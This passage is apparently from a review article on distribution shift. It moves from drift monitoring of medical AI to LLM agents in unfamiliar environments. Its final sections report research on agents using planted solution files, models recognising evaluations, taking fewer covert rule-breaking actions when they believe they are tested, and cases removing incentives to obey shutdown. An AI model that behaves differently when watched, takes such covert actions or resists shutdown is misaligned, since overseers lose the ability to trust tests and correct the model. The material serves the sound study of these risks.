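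Repeating a test also produces false alarms. A hospital that ran one every day at the 5% level would expect about 18 in a year in which nothing changed. Later methods therefore accumulate evidence over time. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used a cumulative sum to monitor how often chest X-ray tools reported each finding. Suppose a tool normally reports a finding on 20% of images, and the hospital wants to detect a doubling of the odds, which would raise the rate to 33%. Each positive report adds log(0.333/0.2) = 0.51 to the sum, and each negative one subtracts 0.18, but the sum never goes below zero. At the normal rate the average step is −0.04, so the sum stays low. At the higher rate it is +0.05, so the sum climbs until it crosses a limit. Luis and colleagues chose the limits by simulation so that a stable tool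 would trigger a false alarm about 5% of the time.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) describes other successors. WATCH adapts to the stream and gives more information about the kind of change. A method by Amoukou and colleagues trains a model to predict the classifier's errors and monitors those predictions, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

### Alarms and harm

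Badea and colleagues tested directly whether an alarm means that a classifier is doing worse. A change δ in a classifier's activations has no effect on its outputs if Wδ = 0, where W is the matrix of last-layer weights. They made six such changes in two chest X-ray classifiers. Every output stayed the same to within rounding error, but a monitor of the activations raised an alarm every time, while a monitor of the logits never raised one.

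They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The activation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit monitor in 52%. The shift in the average output probabilities best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen. After correction for multiple comparisons, the activation signals predicted this no better than guessing the average harm seen under other alterations. But an activation signal best predicted losses in AUROC, so engineers must decide which kind of harm matters before they choose a monitor. Both classifiers had also fallen short of the study's minimum AUROC on the original images, so the exact control with unchanged outputs is the more convincing result.

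### Records from hospitals

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic was a large shift with a known date. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. A classifier checked each image for 14 findings. To detect drift, a monitor combined the classifier's outputs with image representations from a second network and compared samples of 500 images from separate 30-day windows.

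The monitor detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, but with a delay that Kore and colleagues do not give in days. Some delay is inevitable when a window has to fill with new images. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed. COVID-19 was not one of the findings the classifier could report, so the stable AUROC doesn't show whether it was adequate for the new patients.

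Subtler changes took more images to detect. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients, samples of 500 images never gave a significant result. With 4,000 images, the monitor detected the change once added men made up 40% of the sample. A small clinic might need months to collect that many X-rays. Sensitivity also varied between groups for reasons the researchers could not explain. Adding 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients aged 65 or over it took 30%.

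In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in the Toronto area. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They found no shift when they tested the pandemic period as a whole, but when they tested 14-day windows they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown.

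A larger sample can therefore hide a temporary change. Suppose a hospital admits 50 patients a month, and the average score rises by half a standard deviation in April only. April's average is 3.5 standard errors above normal, but the average over six months that include April is 1.4 above, which could easily be chance.

Subasri and colleagues also found that upgrading the troponin blood test caused no detectable shift. Changes in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests did cause a detectable shift, and predictions worsened for several groups of patients, with AUROC falling by 0.12 for those with respiratory disease. A change in doctors' habits can therefore affect a model more than a change in equipment.

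*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four clinical systems that stayed in use without retraining. Changes in workflow, such as missing or late data, were more closely associated with worse performance than changes in the patient population were. Calibration often deteriorated before discrimination did, and a rise in missing inputs gave an early warning that did not require data on patients' outcomes.

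A model can fail in practice even when its AUROC is stable. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) applied a model trained on 2016 and 2017 data to emergency patients from the next six years. Its AUROC was 0.860 on the training data and averaged 0.875 afterwards. But the average daily error in the number of beds it predicted rose from 0.04 to 7.42, mostly between 2020 and 2022. This can happen because AUROC doesn't measure calibration. If 150 patients arrive each day and every predicted probability of admission is 5 percentage points too high, AUROC is unaffected but the forecast is 7.5 beds too high.

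A new scanner can cause failures in a system already in use, a change that calibration experiments can only imitate with stored images. In *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), the Mayo Clinic's radiology team describes monitoring 17 algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. One outlines arteries in the head and neck, and its developers had used only images from conventional CT scanners. After the clinic installed photon-counting scanners, the algorithm began to fail without producing any output. Staff reported the failures one at a time, and each looked different. The team did not find the common cause until its annual review for 2024: the new scanners often produced larger images and thinner slices.

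When the algorithm worked, specialists finished a case in a median of 19 minutes, compared with 44 when it failed. On some of the large images, the program ran for over an hour before it stopped. The team added a rule to keep images larger than 512 × 512 pixels, or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, away from the algorithm, and began work on a new model. The rule uses only information stored with each image, not a detection score from a neural network. These failures were easy to count because the algorithm produced no output, but if it had drawn the wrong arteries, a person would have had to notice.

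### Estimating accuracy without labels

Operators usually want to know how accurate the model still is, which a shift test doesn't measure. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, but this is too high if the model has become overconfident. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC). This method uses labelled examples from the training distribution to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of examples above it equals the model's accuracy on them. It then estimates accuracy on new data as the share of new examples above that threshold.

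Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of clear photographs and gives 90% of them a confidence above 0.72. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) then uses 0.72 as its threshold. If only 62% of foggy photographs exceed it, ATC estimates an accuracy of 62% on those photographs, even if their average confidence is still 0.80. ATC estimates the number of errors without identifying them, so the classifier may be wrong on some photographs above the threshold and right on some below it.

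Another approach estimates the error rate as the rate at which two separately trained networks disagree, which misses any mistakes they share. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on familiar data. Living-17 is a set of animal photographs in 17 broad categories.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
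| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Amazon reviews, natural shift | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row. Disagreement did especially badly on the Amazon reviews, perhaps because both networks started from the same pretrained language model. But ATC was still off by 14.5 points when the categories contained new kinds of animal, which is when an operator would most need a reliable estimate.

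No method can avoid such failures in general. Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, one can determine its accuracy on new data only if the full distribution of the labelled familiar data and the distribution of the new, unlabelled inputs together determine the probability of each label given each new input. Unlimited data of these two kinds therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

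Suppose a classifier calls a patient sick whenever an X-ray shows a shadow. Among 1,000 familiar patients, 160 of the 200 sick ones and 80 of the 800 healthy ones have a shadow, so the classifier is right 88% of the time. Later, 660 of 1,000 new X-rays show a shadow, up from 240, and at least three explanations fit this increase.

| What changed | Sick patients | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The disease became more common, and sick and healthy patients look as they did before | 800 | 82% |
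| More patients have shadows, and a shadow indicates disease as often as before | 458 | 76% |
| A new scanner adds false shadows to healthy patients' images | 200 | 46% |

The classifier's outputs are identical in all three cases, so any method that uses only unlabelled images must give the same estimate for each. Statisticians call the first case label shift, and the second is the strict form of covariate shift. If the hospital knows which one has occurred, it can calculate the accuracy. A few labelled patients would rule out the third case.

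The example also shows that estimating accuracy is closely related to estimating how many patients are sick. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves for two classes that a perfect method for calibrating a classifier on new data, estimating the share of each class, or predicting accuracy would also solve the other two problems.

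The proofs are constructive. Averaging calibrated probabilities of disease gives the share of patients who are sick. Applying a perfect estimator of that share to each group of patients with the same score gives the calibrated probability for that score. Applying a perfect predictor of accuracy separately to the patients called sick and those called healthy also gives the share who are sick. In the second case above, the classifier is right about 440 of the 660 patients it calls sick and wrong about 18 of the 340 it calls healthy, so 458 are sick.

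No method can calibrate a classifier under every possible shift either, because it would then also predict accuracy under every shift. The equivalence holds only for methods that work on any chosen subgroup, so an estimate that is right for a whole batch because its errors cancel does not solve the other tasks. Moreo also adapted existing methods from each task to the other two, and the adapted methods were often competitive with those designed for the task.

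### Gaps in the field evidence

Hospitals could answer many of these questions with labels, but labels are expensive and often late. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes current monitoring in radiology as retrospectively comparing a model's outputs with labels that radiologists must laboriously produce. Kore and colleagues instead used software to extract labels from radiologists' reports, but a distribution shift can affect that software too.

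Even with correct labels, an audit can misstate a model's accuracy if the audited patients no longer represent those the hospital treats. Kore and colleagues warn of this with an example much like the following. A model is right for 90% of men and 80% of women, and the hospital audits 90 men and 10 women each month. The audit shows 89% accuracy. If women come to make up 90% of the hospital's patients, the true accuracy falls to 81%, but the audit still shows 89% because it samples the same number of men and women as before.

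Clinicians' agreement with a model is not a safe substitute for labels. Luis and colleagues had readers accept or reject the outputs of two commercial chest X-ray tools over three months, in a simulated deployment at two British hospital trusts. At one trust, the readers accepted more outputs over time. The study suggests that they were becoming too reliant on the tools. If so, rising agreement could hide a fall in accuracy.

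Field records also rarely show what caused an alarm. During the pandemic, a new disease appeared on X-rays while patients with other conditions stayed away, so either change or both could have caused the alarm in Mississauga. Experiments with altered images can separate such causes, but they can't establish how often each occurs in practice.

Many failures probably never enter the published record. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that people report few of the adverse events involving medical devices. It recommends that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays that an autonomous system labels normal. This would find errors that nobody had reason to report, but finding rare errors requires large samples. If radiologists re-read 300 of these X-rays and found no missed disease, the system could still be missing disease in up to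 1% of all the X-rays it labels normal, at 95% confidence.

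## Evidence from agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and reading the results. Most current agents use a language model to choose the actions. An agent's actions influence its next input, so it can move itself out of its training distribution, whereas a chest X-ray classifier has no influence on which image it receives next.

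Suppose a coding agent makes a mistake on 1% of the steps that resemble its training. If its mistakes had no later effects, it would take an average of 0.5 wrong steps in a 50-step task. If instead its first mistake, perhaps deleting a file, left it in a situation so unfamiliar that every later step was wrong too, the average would be 10.9. Detecting the unfamiliar situation could prevent most of these wrong steps, but only if the agent then stopped or asked for help.

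### How uncertainty builds up over a run

An agent is uncertain about what its tools and users will return, as well as about its own choices. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, write the total uncertainty of a run as

U(run) = U(request) + Σ_t [U(action_t | history) + U(result_t | action_t, history)]

where U can be the entropy. Most methods for language models estimate only the action terms. The result terms are harder, because an agent's own token probabilities are a poor model of what a customer will write. Uncertainty can also shrink during a run, for example when a flight-booking agent asks for a missing date. Simply averaging it over the steps can therefore mislead. In one customer-service test, the average action uncertainty fell more sharply late in failed runs than in successful ones.

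*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows with a two-step example that good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole task. Suppose both steps have to succeed, and the agent is 50% confident in each. Multiplying the two confidences gives the task a 25% chance of success. But if one hidden fact decides both steps together, such as whether a password still works, each step succeeds half the time and so does the task. If the hidden fact instead lets exactly one of the steps succeed, the confidences can still be perfectly calibrated, but the task always fails.

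Lin and colleagues measured how errors at different steps depend on one another in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. A planning program computed the distance to the goal after every step, and a step counted as wrong if it increased that distance. For an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no wrong step among those 20. The actual figure was 62%, because wrong steps clustered in the same runs.

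The Qwen agent took its first wrong step about a third of the way through a run, and the agent based on Llama 3.1 8B about a fifth of the way through. Both agents stated an average confidence of about 85% in that action. In roughly 60% of these runs the agent later got back to where it had been, but it completed the task in only 10% of them with Qwen and 8% with Llama. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the mistake, since each run was limited to 50 steps. An early error may also partly be a sign that the task was hard, rather than the cause of the failure.

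### Agents' predictions of their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, which require changes to several files of real software. Before, during and after each attempt, they asked the same model in a separate session how likely the attempt was to succeed.

| Model | Actual success | Average prediction after the attempt | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after the attempt |
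| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not improve the ranking for any of the models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. But with only 100 tasks, the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance.

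Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through an attempt to 17% at three quarters. It fell by about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed, so Claude's growing doubt was almost useless as a warning of failure.

Asking the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, this lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, so ordinary recalibration would have worked at least as well. Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, so it may have become better at telling good solutions from bad ones, but the increase could also be due to chance.

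Other scores have performed little better. Oh and colleagues tested whether token probabilities, entropy and stated confidence could predict the outcome on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69 with GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5.

Lin and colleagues asked their ALFWorld agents at every step how likely they were to complete the task. The table compares these forecasts with a prediction based only on the number of steps taken so far. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means overconfidence.

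| Model | Gap in steps 1–10 | Gap in steps 41–50 | AUROC of the forecast | AUROC of the step count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −12 | +42 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +30 | +83 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

Successful runs tend to end early, so most runs that reach step 41 fail. The agents' forecasts of success did not fall enough to reflect this, and an engineer could have predicted failure better from the step count. Llama's forecasts were worse than chance because it tended to be more confident in runs that failed.

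Both models are small, but a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also overconfident. It answered 72% of a set of questions that required looking up several articles, and it overestimated its chance of success at every step. Its early forecasts were too high by an average of 25 percentage points. On this task, its forecasts ranked runs better than the step count did, but the step count carried almost no information because the runs averaged fewer than three steps.

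Researchers disagree about whether an early warning of failure is possible. *Last Step Matters* (2026) argues that early uncertainty cannot predict failure in long tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training can turn a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal. The training uses reinforcement learning in which the agent already attempts each task several times, so the outcomes provide labels without extra runs. Such training can teach an agent which familiar tasks it tends to fail, but this knowledge may not carry over to an environment it has never tried.

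### Planted solutions

A signal inside a model is of little use if it doesn't change the agent's behavior. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to something unexpected by planting complete solutions to their tasks. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday jobs such as email through simulated apps, they added a command documented as returning the complete solution to the task.

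They recorded how often an agent's commands revealed the planted solution, and how often the agent then opened, ran or otherwise referred to it. The table gives the range for three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning fine-tuned on command-line tasks. The last two columns show how often gpt-oss-120b completed the task.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution | Success without a planted solution | Success with one |
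| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

An agent might have good reason to leave such a file alone, since it could be a trap and developers often try to train models not to cheat. Engländer and colleagues therefore had GLM-4.7 classify the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote after seeing a solution they did not use. The classifier found no runs in which the agent suspected a trap, and few in which the agent preferred to solve the task by itself. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning did not mention the solution in at least 96% of these runs. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in half of them, usually in passing.

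On Terminal-Bench, more reasoning also led to more use of the file, which would be surprising if the agents were avoiding it on purpose. After seeing the solution, gpt-oss-120b used it 18% of the time with low reasoning effort and 46% with high effort. On AppWorld, use stayed near zero at every effort level.

The agents could use the solutions. When gpt-oss-120b was prompted to consider whether anything it had just observed was relevant, its use of the solutions on Terminal-Bench rose from 37% to 53%. When the task included an instruction to run the file, the model did so in 95% of runs. Changing the file's name made little difference, even when the name was an instruction to read the file first.

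Giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool made them complete more tasks but use the planted solutions less often. Narrower training had a similar effect. A model fine-tuned on AppWorld tasks solved more of them on the first attempt than one fine-tuned on a broader range of command-line tasks (44% against 35%), but it was less likely to try the planted command at least once in ten attempts (27% against 42%). Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents learn from examples in which every result is the one they were looking for. They tried three kinds of fine-tuning to correct this, but none made agents use the planted solutions more often.

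These results are good evidence that the agents often continue with a plan after seeing something that should make them reconsider it, but they are weaker evidence about safety. Written reasoning may omit what influenced a decision, so a model trained to avoid shortcuts could notice a solution and skip it without saying so. An extra file, though unexpected, is also not far from the training data. A better test for safety would plant something that an agent should never ignore, such as a note that the instructions are out of date.

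### Environments with hidden rules

In an environment with unfamiliar rules, an agent has to replace its expectations with what it observes. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games whose rules are new or contradict common sense. In one, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work achieves nothing. Agents play each game five or ten times and can keep notes between attempts, but their weights don't change. The table gives normalised scores for some of the eleven models, all run with the same agent software.

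| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |

The human figures come from the best performers among 21 to 30 students in each game, so they are a poor guide to how a typical person would do. After a worse attempt, the top three people in each game set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. Agents more often repeated a strategy that had partly worked. The surrounding software also affected agents' scores. GPT-5.6-SOL's best score rose from 57.0 to 74.3 when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

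Ten of the games change the characters, objects or layout between attempts but keep the rules. Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.1 points per attempt when nothing changed and by 3.5 in these games. Sonnet 5's rate fell from 4.9 to 2.2. Some agents remembered what had worked but not why, and kept choosing the same position on a menu after the menu had changed. But Qwen 3.8 Max improved slightly faster when the games changed.

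Agents can also fail to adapt to a change that the environment announces. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents in a grid game where they collect keys and leave through a door. The conditions change every 25 steps, which can make movement less reliable or use more energy, and the agent can read a log of these changes. GPT-5.2 won 48% of games on the smallest grid and 26% on the largest, while Gemini 3 Pro won 50% and 38%. Some agents stuck to early guesses about the rules and failed to adjust after a change. With 50 games per grid size, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the ranking of the leading models is uncertain.

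Further training in an unfamiliar environment can narrow an agent's behaviour. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured unfamiliarity by the perplexity a small language model assigns to descriptions of the environment. Perplexity was 164 for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle drawn with text symbols, and 6 for ALFWorld, which uses ordinary sentences.

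Reinforcement learning on Sokoban raised the success rate of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16% to 26%. But the chance of at least one success in eight attempts fell from 47% to 34%, because the attempts had become more alike. Chen and colleagues then added plain descriptions of where things were, and trained the model to predict the results of its actions before rewarding it for success. The success rate rose to 60%, and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose to 70%. At least for small models, then, part of the difficulty came from how the environment was described, and high perplexity was a partial sign of it.

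### Uncertainty and deference to people

An agent needs more than a reliable estimate of its chance of failure to decide what to do. Lin and colleagues point out that two runs can be equally likely to fail even though a short question would save one and the other is beyond recovery. They recommend estimating how much an intervention would improve the outcome, and intervening while recovery is still possible.

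The right intervention also depends on the source of the uncertainty. An agent may have low confidence because many products look alike, or because the customer never said what size to buy. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) prompts the model for two numbers at each step, its confidence in the action and its doubt about whether the request is complete. If the doubt exceeds a threshold, the agent asks the user. Half the tasks in the test lacked a necessary detail. Agents were scored on asking at the right times using F1, which accounts for both missed and needless questions. On ALFWorld tasks, the method raised this score by an average of 73% across five models, compared with prompting for a single confidence.

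Uncertainty can also give an agent a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analyse a robot that can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether it should act. The robot is unsure of the action's value to the person, U, which may be negative. The person knows U and allows the action only if U is positive. Switching off is worth 0, so the robot's gain from deferring is

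E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative. It is zero when the robot is certain that the action is good or certain that it is bad, because the person's decision then gives the robot no information.

Suppose an agent is considering deleting files to free disk space. Deletion has a value of 10 if nobody needs the files and −40 if somebody does. Asking first takes a person's time, which counts as −1. Asking avoids the loss of 40, so it is worthwhile whenever the probability that somebody needs the files exceeds 1/40, or 2.5%. In the offices where the agent learned its job, only 1% of files in folders called "temp" were still needed. It now works for a company whose staff keep current projects in those folders, and 30% of the files are needed.

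| Probability that somebody needs the files | Value of deleting at once | Value of asking first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1%, the agent's estimate | 9.5 | 8.9 |
| 10%, a more cautious estimate | 5 | 8 |
| 30%, the true figure | −5 | 6 |

The agent deletes the files without asking, although asking would be better by 11. Even without knowing the true figure, it would have asked if the new company had seemed unfamiliar enough to raise its estimate to 10%. An agent that doesn't notice that its environment is unfamiliar can therefore stop deferring too early, even if its goals are exactly right.

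The argument depends on the person's judgement. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten. An agent that estimates a 10% chance of harm should still ask, since asking is worth 6.7 and acting is worth 5. An agent that estimates a 1% chance should not ask, even if asking carries no penalty, because the person would block too many harmless deletions. The agent's model of what people want also has to be roughly right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives cases in which an error in that model removes the incentive to obey a shutdown command.

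*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) offers a way to turn unfamiliarity into this kind of uncertainty. Designers write a reward function with certain environments in mind. The robot treats what they wrote as evidence about what they wanted, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(true reward | written reward, training environments) ∝ P(written reward | true reward, training environments) × P(true reward)

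For example, designers might reward a robot for reaching a target by short routes over grass and dirt, without considering lava because their training maps contained none. They would have written the same reward whether they thought lava was harmless or disastrous. The reward is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as before. If the robot plans cautiously, it goes around the lava, whereas a robot that followed the reward literally might drive through it.

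The method still needs the robot to represent lava as different from dirt, which is the same detection problem. The robot would also avoid harmless new pavement for the same reason it avoids lava.

### Recognising tests

An agent that recognises a changed situation will not necessarily become more cautious. The change from tests to real use may matter most to developers, because they rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release.

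*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to judge whether 1,000 conversations and agent runs, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests or real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro separated the two with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on agent runs than on ordinary conversations. Because the models were asked directly, the result doesn't show how often they would consider the question unprompted. They may also have relied on the format of well-known benchmarks.

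This ability seems to improve with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues used linear probes to distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The probes were more accurate in larger models, and their accuracy roughly followed a power law.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their reasoning included the thought that they were being tested.

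Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and 10% of the cases it classifies as real use. If it classifies 80% of each correctly, it breaks the rule in 2.8% of tests and 8.2% of real cases. If it classifies 95% of each correctly, the figures are 1.45% and 9.55%. As the model gets better at telling the two apart, it looks safer in tests but breaks the rule more often in real use.

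Developers can try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code in a different style when it recognised a test. Adding a vector to its activations made it write as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. They trained this behaviour deliberately, so the method may work less well on behaviour that arises by itself.
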